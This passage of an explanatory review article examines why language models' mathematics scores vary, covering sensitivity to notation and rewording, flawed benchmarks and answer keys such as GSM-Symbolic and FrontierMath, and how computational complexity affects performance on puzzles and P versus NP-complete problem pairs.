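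Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting, but their second experiment suggests another explanation. They put several unaltered AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. Decoding a scrambled problem also fills the context with working before the model starts on the mathematics, and both had to fit within 32,000 tokens. Some of the drop in accuracy on scrambled problems may therefore come from the length of the task. Where a model scored zero, as Qwen did when the letters of two problems alternated, it may never have recovered the problem.

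Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, tested symbolic mathematics with almost no words. They turned 100 university-level problems into a set of 35,368. One of the originals is

$$\lim_{x\to 0}\left(\frac{2\tan(x/2)}{x}\right)^{3/x^2}=e^{1/4}.$$

In one variant, Shalyt and colleagues multiply the exponent by sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx), which always equals 1, so the answer doesn't change. In another, they insert the letters A, B and C, and the answer becomes Ae<sup>C/4</sup>. Other variants replace the letters with numbers of up to ten digits. Most of these changes require extra simplification or substitution. They confirmed that the models could simplify each inserted identity on its own, but a model may still make mistakes when it has to do that inside a longer problem.

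Without running code, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 stood out, solving 94% or 95% of the originals and about 78% of the full set. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 87% to 55%, and GPT-4o from 40% to 17%. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that the top systems have gone through a "regime shift" in robustness, and the Ramanujan Machine project, which hosts the test, raised the possibility of a "phase transition" in its summary of an earlier version of their work. Three models are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from steady improvement, and even these three lost about 17 points.

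SymPy, an ordinary algebra program that has never learned from text, solved all the original problems, partly because Shalyt and colleagues had used algebra software to check them, but it solved only 39% of the full set. So a rewrite can be harder for reasons unrelated to how common it is on the internet.

The simplest variants are better evidence that models depend on notation. When Shalyt and colleagues replaced every inserted letter with the number 1, some expressions grew by only 3% or 4%, yet some models lost at least half their accuracy. Multiplying by 1 adds hardly any work, and the added length is too small to explain such a loss.

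| Test | Change | Added work | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirtane and colleagues | new story, wording and letter | none intended | GPT-5: 97.7% to 96.9% | OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B: 75.4% to 63.8% |
| Hao and colleagues | random strings as variable names | copying long names | o3: 51.5% to 46.8% | GPT-4o: about 6.5% to 4.7% |
| Golikov and colleagues | scrambled or disguised text | mostly decoding | GPT-5.4: average loss of 7% | Nemotron-7B: average loss of 55% |
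| Shalyt and colleagues | extra letters, numbers and identities | substitution and simplification | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 95% to 78.5% | GPT-4o: 40% to 16.8% |

### Whether writing code removes the dependence

If a model translates a problem into a program, a computer can do the calculation, and the original wording should stop mattering after the translation. An early version of this method, *PAL* (2022), scored 72.0%, compared with 19.7% for a model that answered without intermediate reasoning. Accuracy dropped to 47.8% when the programs were more compressed, so much of the gain seems to have come from writing out the steps, which a model can also do in English.

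The same problem affects the comparison that Nath and colleagues published in July 2026, using the bus problem and others from a set of 85. Five models had to reply with only a final answer in the baseline and write Python in the other condition, so any advantage for code could come from the chance to write down some working.

Switching to code didn't consistently narrow the gap between problems written as stories, equations and equations in words, and for Llama 3.3 70B the gap grew. The switch made a statistically detectable difference on stories and equations, but the effects were small (between 0.03 and 0.07 on a scale with a maximum of 1). Code also introduced new kinds of failure, and most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures came from breaking the output format rules, not from bad mathematics.

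Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, made a fairer comparison by letting the model reason in English when it wasn't writing code. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 1,000 pairs of school word problems, each an original and a GSM-Symbolic variant with new names and numbers. Its accuracy fell on the variants by 1.3 points with written reasoning, 1.7 with a single program and 1.4 with programs written step by step. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

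They may be even less meaningful than the test suggests, because many of the 1,000 pairs came from the same templates. In one template, Allan buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The number of cannolis could mean the 60 he has just bought or the 100 he now owns. Both code methods failed on 9 of the 11 variants of this problem, and written reasoning failed on 2. An interpreter can't correct a wrong reading of the problem, because it only runs the program it is given.

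Using code helps when a rewrite makes the calculation harder for the model. As Kutakh recounts, when PAL's developers put much larger numbers into word problems, written reasoning lost about 70% of its accuracy and PAL lost about 14%. On ASyMOB, code raised GPT-4o's overall score from 17% to 35%, but it lowered o4-mini's from 78% to 76% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 79% to 70%. Code makes up for weak arithmetic and algebra, and these newer models were already better at both.

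### Weak models and strong models

The view holds up well for weaker models. Some lose ten points or more when a problem's story changes, and some lose half their accuracy when an expression includes a few extra factors of 1, even though neither change adds much work.

Ordinary rewording now makes little difference to stronger models on school-level problems. Their larger drops in accuracy come mostly from rewrites that also add work. But a model can score high and still depend somewhat on how a problem is written. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, where they ran their earlier tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

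In o1, the gap between common and rare tasks had almost vanished. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by choosing words that all began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. GPT-5 scored nearly perfectly on reworded school problems, but a similar effect may still appear on harder problems or in the length of its reasoning.

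Later training can greatly reduce a model's dependence on how a problem is written. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pre-trained model as DeepSeek-V3, so the two learned from the same internet text. On the ASyMOB variants with inserted identities, Shalyt and colleagues found that V3 solved 39% and R1 solved 80%. The gap was much smaller on the original problems, where V3 solved 78% and R1 solved 94%. Later training can evidently teach a model to work around many of the habits it picks up from predicting text.

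Differences in notation also can't explain some of the widest gaps between problem families, because Arkoudas and Batzoglou found such gaps among eight families written in the same minimal logic.

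## The view that much of the variation comes from faulty measurement

Faults in a test's questions, answer key or statistical analysis can make a model look less consistent than it is. The best-documented dispute over such faults concerns GSM-Symbolic, the 2024 test that includes the kiwi problem. People still cite the test as evidence that language models don't really reason.

### What GSM-Symbolic reported

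Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on new versions of problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They wanted new versions because models may have seen the public ones in training. They turned 100 of the test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-problem test.

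Scores varied between versions, and Gemma 2 9B's best was more than 12 points above its worst. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the 50 new scores. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The strongest models' scores barely changed, however. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and averaged 94.9% on the new versions, so the dispute over these variants is mostly about small models.

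Accuracy also fell when extra clauses made the problems harder. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The hardest version adds a further price cut to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, so an hour costs $18. On problems with two added clauses, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, and GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 88.0%. Some drop is unsurprising because the added clauses require more calculation.

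The clauses meant to be irrelevant had the largest effect on strong models. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-mini from 94.5% to 66.0% and o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce the reasoning steps in their training data.

### Fifty variants of one question

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the drops in score on the 50 new versions were due to chance. The test treats the score on the original problems as exact, so all the uncertainty comes from the spread of the new scores.

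Gemma 2 27B, for example, scored 92.0% on the original problems and averaged 88.3% over 50 sets of new versions, with a standard deviation of 2.56 points. The standard error of that average is 2.56/√50, or 0.36 points, so the fall of 3.7 points is about ten standard errors. But the original score comes from only 100 problems, so as an estimate of the model's ability it has a standard error of about 2.7 points. With that uncertainty included, the fall is only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

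Ivanova and colleagues made this objection soon after the paper appeared. In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They compared a model to a pupil who can do all grade-school problems and no high-school ones. On a test with ten of each, the pupil scores exactly ten every time, so it would be a mistake to treat that score as the result of 20 coin flips. They argued that a true reasoner who solves a problem should likewise solve every version with different names, which Gemma 2 9B did not do.

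Mirzadeh and colleagues had nearly all the models choose the most probable token at every step, which adds no deliberate randomness to the answers. If an answer changes when only a name changes, the name is therefore the likely cause. But changing names can turn wrong answers right as well as right answers wrong, so the average need not fall. The claim that models do worse on new versions of the problems than on the originals, which would suggest contamination, still needs a statistical test.

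Długosz and colleagues ran such a test on 20 of the models, all with open weights. They began from the fact that 50 variants of one question are not 50 separate questions. A model that can't handle a price that changes after ten minutes will probably fail most variants of the phone problem. If answers to variants of the same question have a correlation of ρ, then the number of independent answers that would carry as much information as the 5,000 is

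$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{5000}{1+49\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, that is only 196.

A mixed-effects model handles this by giving every question its own level of difficulty. Write p<sub>ij</sub> for the chance that a language model solves version j of question i. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1V_{ij}+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where V is 0 for the original and 1 for a variant. The term u<sub>i</sub> is a "random effect" that makes question i easier or harder than average in all its versions. The "fixed effect" β<sub>1</sub> is what remains, the typical change from an original to its own variants. Its exponential is the odds ratio, which is below 1 if variants are harder.

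For Gemma 2 9B, the odds of solving a variant were 0.43 times the odds of solving the original. If the model had a 90% chance of solving an original (odds of 9 to 1), it would have about a 79% chance of solving a variant (3.9 to 1). Differences between questions were far larger. The odds of solving a question one standard deviation easier than average were about 24 times the odds of solving an average one.

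To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each question together with its variants. They did this 2,000 times, refitting the model each time. For Gemma 2 9B, the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.17 to 0.92, so it only just excluded 1.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change when tested individually. After a standard correction for making 20 comparisons, only Microsoft's phi-2 still did, falling from 60.0% to 39.7%.

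However, a change that isn't significant may still be real. With only 100 original problems, the analysis can't reliably detect modest falls. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score fell by 7.1 points, for example, and that fall wasn't statistically significant. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average change was a fall of 5.3 points. The 20 results aren't independent, because every model answered the same originals, and those originals may have been slightly easier than their variants. Even so, a small general fall is a more natural reading of these numbers than no fall.

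Gemma 7B had the largest fall in the 2024 results, from 50.0% to 25.6%, but in the rerun by Długosz and colleagues it fell by only 0.3 points. The 2024 table gives the same 25.6%, with the same standard deviation, for the model's instruction-tuned version, so one of the two entries is probably a copying mistake.

### Larger numbers in the new problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues slightly widened the number ranges so that each template had enough valid combinations to make 50 problems. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger whole numbers than the originals. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 12 percentage points.

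They then gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers:

$$\gamma=\sum_n \log_{10} n.$$

A question that contains 8 and 15 has a load of about 2.1, and one that contains 80 and 150 has a load of about 4.1, because each extra digit adds one. Adding this load to the mixed-effects model gives an estimate of how much harder the variants are than originals with equally large numbers.

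Długosz and colleagues also changed the eight worked examples that come before each question in the prompt. One version gave the solutions in English under fixed headings, and another gave them as Python functions, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The table shows the eight models with significant changes.

| Model | Change in points, standard prompt | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number load | Change, English with headings | Change, Python with headings |
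|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | −17.0 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| Gemma 2B | −7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | +2.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Mathstral 7B | −6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | −0.3 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | −2.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | −8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | −8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | −5.8 | −2.9 |

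After the adjustment for number load, four of the eight changes were no longer significant, but the adjustment had a smaller effect than that count suggests. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved much closer to 1, while Gemma 2B's only rose from 0.42 to 0.49, which was enough to lose significance because the original result was borderline.

For phi-2, arithmetic does seem to be the main problem. It lost 17 points when it worked in English and only two when it wrote Python. Its odds ratio stayed low after the adjustment for number load, but that measure is crude and leaves out fractions, carrying and the size of intermediate results.

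Most of the other drops also shrank when the models worked in English with headings, so Python's arithmetic can't be the whole reason. Długosz and colleagues think Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral relied on patterns from their training data, since nothing else the team tried explained the drops. Chance may also have contributed to the shrinkage, because the team picked these eight models for their significant drops under the standard prompt, and results picked for being large tend to be smaller when measured again.

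Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic errors as an explanation and dismissed them. They extracted the equations from answers by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. This small difference grows over a solution with several equations. If a solution has four equations and one mistake ruins it, the chance of making no mistakes falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, or by 2.3 points. The model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points in the 2024 results and by 3.4 in the rerun. Arithmetic could therefore account for a noticeable part of the fall, though perhaps not all of it.

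### When an irrelevant clause is relevant

The statistical objections don't apply to the irrelevant-clause test, where scores fell too far for chance to explain. The objection to that test is that many of the clauses were relevant.

Researchers checked this in the March 2026 replication, which tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. Opus wrote 945 new clauses, using the published examples as a guide. GPT-5.5 labelled each one as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant, and only 117 passed the audit. Accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024 when all 945 clauses were used, but by between 0 and 2 points on the 117 that passed.

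One rejected clause concerned a basketball player called Qasim, three of whose baskets turned out on review to be worth two points instead of three. Suppose the problem says that he made ten three-point baskets and asks for his total. Without the clause, he has 30 points. With it, he has

$$7\times3+3\times2=27.$$

The answer key would still give 30, because the clause was not meant to affect the answer. A model that read the clause carefully and answered 27 would be marked wrong.

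One accepted clause mentioned a 15% discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors. A customer who buys 30 anchors at $20 each doesn't qualify and owes $600, but a model that turned every number into an operation would take off 15% and answer $510. This clause tests the weakness that Mirzadeh and colleagues described, but clauses like it did little or no harm to models' performance.

The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the researchers used the version that was current when GSM-Symbolic came out. Two years of progress therefore can't explain the model's small loss.

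The examples published in 2024 vary in how far a flaw in the question could explain the wrong answer. One asks how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. Both their reading and the question itself are strange. Another problem gives current prices for school supplies, adds that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is hard to defend as a reasonable interpretation.

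Mirzadeh and colleagues also report some evidence that ambiguity isn't the full explanation. In one experiment, they put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an extra clause that the solution didn't use. A model that was merely unsure whether to use such clauses should have learned from these examples to ignore the clauses. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. Both models are small, so this doesn't settle what happened with GPT-4o.

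The clauses Opus wrote for the replication may be easier or harder to ignore than the originals. With 117 problems and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error on one score is about four points either way, so the test rules out a fall of 30 points but not one of three or four.

The choice of auditor also affects which clauses are accepted. Opus labelled the same clauses and accepted 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The falls were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, but both auditors are language models. If language models share a tendency to see relevance where people see none, they would reject the very clauses that mislead other models, and the rest would look harmless. Having people judge the clauses would help to rule this out.

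### Wrong answers in the answer key

More attempts can reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct a mistake in the answer key. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote for the research group Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem, but a second review of a random sample still found errors in about one in 20.

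Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in May 2026 saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the group revised the benchmark the next month. In Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, it corrected 123 problems and removed five. In Tier 4, which is research-level mathematics, it corrected 12 and removed seven. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42%.

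The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a few earlier cases. In one problem, the grading program was faulty, and regrading showed that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had answered correctly. In another, the problem statement was wrong, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it after Epoch AI corrected it. Each problem was worth about two percentage points on the 48-problem test. Epoch AI also found a mistake in a public sample problem, which several models had solved correctly as printed.

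Errors like these can look like the limits of a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled 127 runs of various models and found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. It estimated that further runs would bring the total to 70% at most. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. GPT-5 solved none of ten unsolved problems when given another 100 attempts at each.

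But 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers later needed correction or removal. A model gets no credit for finding the right answer, even 100 times, if the answer key is wrong. If models could never get credit for a flawed problem, the highest possible score was about 57%. That exactly matches the share that models had solved, though the match is partly luck, since some flaws were probably slight enough for a model to reach the expected answer anyway. Still, many of the problems that seemed too hard may simply have been flawed.

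Scores rose after the correction. GPT-5.5 had scored 51.7% on Tiers 1–3 and 35.4% on Tier 4 of the old version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the corrected version, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Part of that difference comes from Claude Fable 5 being the newer model, but Epoch AI says scores were higher across the board. By late September, GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 100% on the corrected Tier 4, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4* on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results.

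Technical problems also affected some scores. Epoch AI counted 21 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 290 answers as wrong because of connection errors, in a run where the model scored 10%. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 scored 25% under the usual token limit and 29% with a limit ten times as high.

Scores on small groups of problems also differ by chance. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that it didn't. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, and even this gap of 30 percentage points wasn't statistically significant.

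### Differences that remain after the corrections

Faulty answer keys can explain why models score higher in one field than another only if the keys' error rates differ between fields. Suppose a model can solve every valid problem, and the key is wrong for 10% of the algebra problems and 40% of the topology problems. The model will score about 90% in algebra and 60% in topology, although it is equally good at both. Comparisons between fields should therefore include the answer key's error rate for each field.

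In FrontierMath, the errors were spread fairly evenly across difficulty levels, affecting 43% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4, so they can't have caused much of the 16-point gap between GPT-5.5's two scores. The errors lowered all the models' scores, but Epoch AI found that the models ranked in a similar order after the correction.

Faulty measurement is a good explanation for many of the small drops in accuracy on reworded school problems, and for much of the large drop when problems include irrelevant clauses. It is a weaker explanation for GPT-4's results on ciphers. A program can generate the messages and their answers, so mistakes in the answer key are unlikely, but GPT-4 still did far better with a shift of three than with a shift of two.

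Faulty measurement does not explain the gap between families of logic problems in ProofGrid, where a program checked every proof and the problems contained no stories for a model to misread. The easiest family, implication chains, and the hardest, subset-cardinality, differ in how much a model has to work out before it can write a proof.

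## The view that some kinds of problem are harder to compute

The third explanation is that some problem families need longer chains of steps or larger searches. Any solver, whether a language model, a person or an ordinary computer program, should do worse on such families. This could explain the gap between ProofGrid's families.

Computer scientists have a detailed theory of which problems take a lot of computation, so researchers can check whether language models struggle with the same ones.

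### Easy to check and hard to solve

The standard example is satisfiability. The task is to make a logical formula true by choosing true or false for each variable. Here is a formula with three variables, in which ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

$$(x\lor y)\land(\lnot x\lor z)\land(\lnot x\lor\lnot z)\land(\lnot y\lor z)\land(y\lor\lnot z).$$

Each bracket is a clause, and a solution has to make all five clauses true. There are eight ways to assign true or false to x, y and z. If x is true, then ¬x ∨ z forces z to be true and ¬x ∨ ¬z forces it to be false, so x must be false. Then x ∨ y makes y true, and ¬y ∨ z makes z true. The remaining clause, y ∨ ¬z, is also true, so the only solution is x false, y true and z true. Checking it requires evaluating each clause once.

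Every clause in this formula has two parts, so when one part is false the other must be true. A program can pick a value, follow what it forces and quickly check for a contradiction. This makes two-part satisfiability, or 2-SAT, easy even with many variables. In 3-SAT each clause has three parts. If x is false in the clause x ∨ y ∨ z, y or z could be true, and a wrong guess may not lead to a contradiction until much later. Each extra variable also doubles the number of combinations of values, from eight for three variables to about 34 million for 25 and about a quadrillion for 50.

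2-SAT belongs to P, the class of problems that some program can solve in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds.

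3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and a program can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) gives another example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. A fast general method for finding such groups would also give fast methods for 3-SAT, colouring maps with three colours and tens of thousands of other problems. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026, though most computer scientists believe that none does.

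### Why the class says little about one small problem

NP-completeness concerns how fast the computation needed in the worst cases grows as problems get larger. It is almost irrelevant to a formula with three variables, which anyone can solve by trying at most eight combinations of true and false.

Large formulas can be easy too. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) explains that the difficulty of a random 3-SAT formula depends on its number of clauses per variable. Solutions are plentiful when there are few clauses per variable, and contradictions turn up quickly when there are many. The hardest formulas have about 4.26 clauses per variable, the ratio at which random formulas switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one.

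The other formulas can be easy to solve. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026), an ordinary satisfiability program called Glucose was run on random formulas with 60 variables and six clauses per variable. It hit a median of about 44 dead ends before showing that a formula had no solution, even though there are more than a quintillion ways to set 60 variables.

A problem in P can also be difficult in practice, because the fast method may be hard to discover or implement. So the theory predicts only that models will do worse on average on NP-complete problems than on problems in P, and that the gap should grow with the size of the problems.

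### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known attempt to measure how difficulty affects reasoning models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). It tested models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

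All the reasoning models scored close to zero once the puzzles were large enough. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they started to write out less reasoning, even though they were well under their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning ability "collapses" beyond a certain complexity.

Accuracy can fall sharply without a sharp change in ability, though. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It will solve the five-disk puzzle about 73% of the time (0.99 to the 31st power), but the eight-disk puzzle only about 8% of the time. The actual results were less regular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve.

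*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the failures came mostly from the test. A full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi can be too long for a model to write out. At ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit allows about twelve disks. Most of the models failed well before that, so Lawsen suggested that they chose to stop early. In one published output, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

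The second version of the argument doesn't fit the errors well. In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

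Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics, and the program appears in many textbooks, so a model could have remembered it. But the result does show that the models could state the method even when they couldn't carry it out step by step. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the method in the prompt did not help them solve larger puzzles. Together, these results suggest that the difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi lay in carrying out a long chain of steps without a mistake, rather than in finding the right ones.

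Lawsen also objected, correctly, that some of the River Crossing puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues used have no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those puzzles, but added that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

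Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four makes the puzzle easier because one pair can act as the crew, taking another pair across and coming back together for the next. This routine moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. It doesn't work with three seats, so the solver has to search for one of a few workable sequences.

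Neither the size of a puzzle nor the length of its solution is a good measure of its difficulty for a model. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but failed River Crossing with three pairs. They suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rarer on the web, and wrote that computational complexity alone can't show which problem is easier for a model.

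### Twelve families with an easy and a hard version

A better test uses matched pairs of problems that differ in one chosen feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) introduces P2NPCBench, a collection of such pairs covering 12 problem families, each with a version in P and an NP-complete version.

In graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. This is easy with two colours but hard with three. With two colours, if one point is red, its neighbours must be blue, their neighbours must be red, and so on until the program has coloured every point it can reach or found a contradiction. With three colours, a red point's neighbours could be blue or green, and the program may have to try many combinations.

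The models wrote a Python program for each problem and got credit only if it passed every test. On average, the 12 models solved 63.8% of the problems in P and 35.4% of the NP-complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, solved 94.4% and 68.4%. Every model had a lower average on the NP-complete problems, and the NP-complete version had the lower score in 137 of the 144 combinations of model and problem family.

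The table gives seven of the families, with pass@1 as a percentage.

| Family | Version in P | NP-complete version | Average of 12 models, P | Average of 12 models, NP-complete | GPT-5.6 Sol, P | GPT-5.6 Sol, NP-complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | two colours | three colours | 74.7 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 52.4 |
| Satisfiability | two parts per clause | three parts per clause | 70.8 | 45.5 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
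| Finding connected groups | overlapping intervals | any network | 84.3 | 51.3 | 98.5 | 75.4 |
| Job scheduling | two machines, same order for all jobs | each job has its own order | 73.6 | 28.6 | 100.0 | 87.4 |
| Matching | pairs | triples | 69.6 | 64.4 | 92.3 | 78.4 |
| Linear arrangement | trees | any network | 45.5 | 20.1 | 82.1 | 67.5 |
| Edge colouring | two-sided networks | three edges at every point | 26.7 | 24.2 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
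| All 12 families | | | 63.8 | 35.4 | 94.4 | 68.4 |

This is strong evidence that programming tasks are harder for models when the problem is NP-complete than when it is in P, and that the change of class makes them harder. But the differences within P are larger than the average difference between the classes. Models solved 84.3% of the easy problems about connected groups and only 26.7% of the easy problems about colouring edges. Eight of the 12 NP-complete families had higher averages than the edge-colouring problems.

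Edge colouring, for example, is the task of colouring the connections in a network so that no two that meet at a point share a colour. If the network has two sides, with connections only between them, a theorem guarantees that this is possible with as many colours as the largest number of connections at any point. A program still has to find the colouring, by repeatedly swapping colours along paths that alternate between two colours. A model that has learned the theorem but not this method will fail. Linear arrangement on trees also has a fast method, but it is complicated and courses rarely teach it.

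#### More running time

Sayeedi and colleagues concluded that most failures on the NP-complete problems came from programs that were wrong or didn't run. More running time would have helped programs that were correct but slow, but when they scored the problems with limits of 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds, the share solved rose only from 28.5% to 31.9%. No model gained more than 5.1 percentage points.

The small gain isn't enough to establish this, because a correct but slow program would often fail at both time limits. If each extra point in a network doubles the time a search takes, ten times as much time lets the search handle only about three more points.

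The types of failure are better evidence. On the NP-complete problems, 44.1% of failed test cases came from crashes, 33.2% from wrong answers and 22.7% from running out of time. Nearly half of the crashes came from broken or unfinished code, and about a quarter from misreading the input format. These mistakes don't look like failures of search. However, a program that can't run fails all its tests, so counting test cases gives such programs extra weight. Difficulty may also explain some of the unfinished code, since a model that works longer on a hard problem can reach its limit of 32,768 tokens before it finishes the program.

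Some of the tests are too hard for almost any programmer. The three-colour problems include networks of up to about 1,200 points. Sayeedi and colleagues built these networks around a hidden solution and describe them as infeasible to solve by search. Lower scores on them fit the view well, because they reflect the difficulty of the problem more than the ability of the model.

#### Disguised wording

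P2NPCBench also tests how much models depend on familiar wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem up to ten times to make a panel of four other models fail. It changed the setting, removed textbook phrases, stated limits indirectly or put the goal after the rules. Automatic checks were supposed to keep the answer the same. Three student programmers then read 480 of the rewrites and found 20 that had changed the problem or introduced an error. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20, but if the rest have the same error rate, about 70 faulty rewrites remain. The error rate was similar for both kinds of problem, so these errors can't explain a gap of 28 points.

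The disguises lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems in P, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on NP-complete problems. That narrowed the gap between the classes from 24.6 to 14.5 percentage points. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that part of the original gap came from models' familiarity with the standard wording of easy problems, which would fit the text-likelihood account.

This narrowing calls for caution because the problems in P had more accuracy to lose, and both groups lost about a third of their original score. The problems in P also went through more rounds of rewriting, 6.6 on average compared with 5.0, so they may have been better disguised. The exact size of the narrowing is uncertain too, because the 35.4% average across all the NP-complete problems is lower than the score on either the plain or the fully disguised versions. Intermediate rewrites or different ways of averaging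 might explain that.

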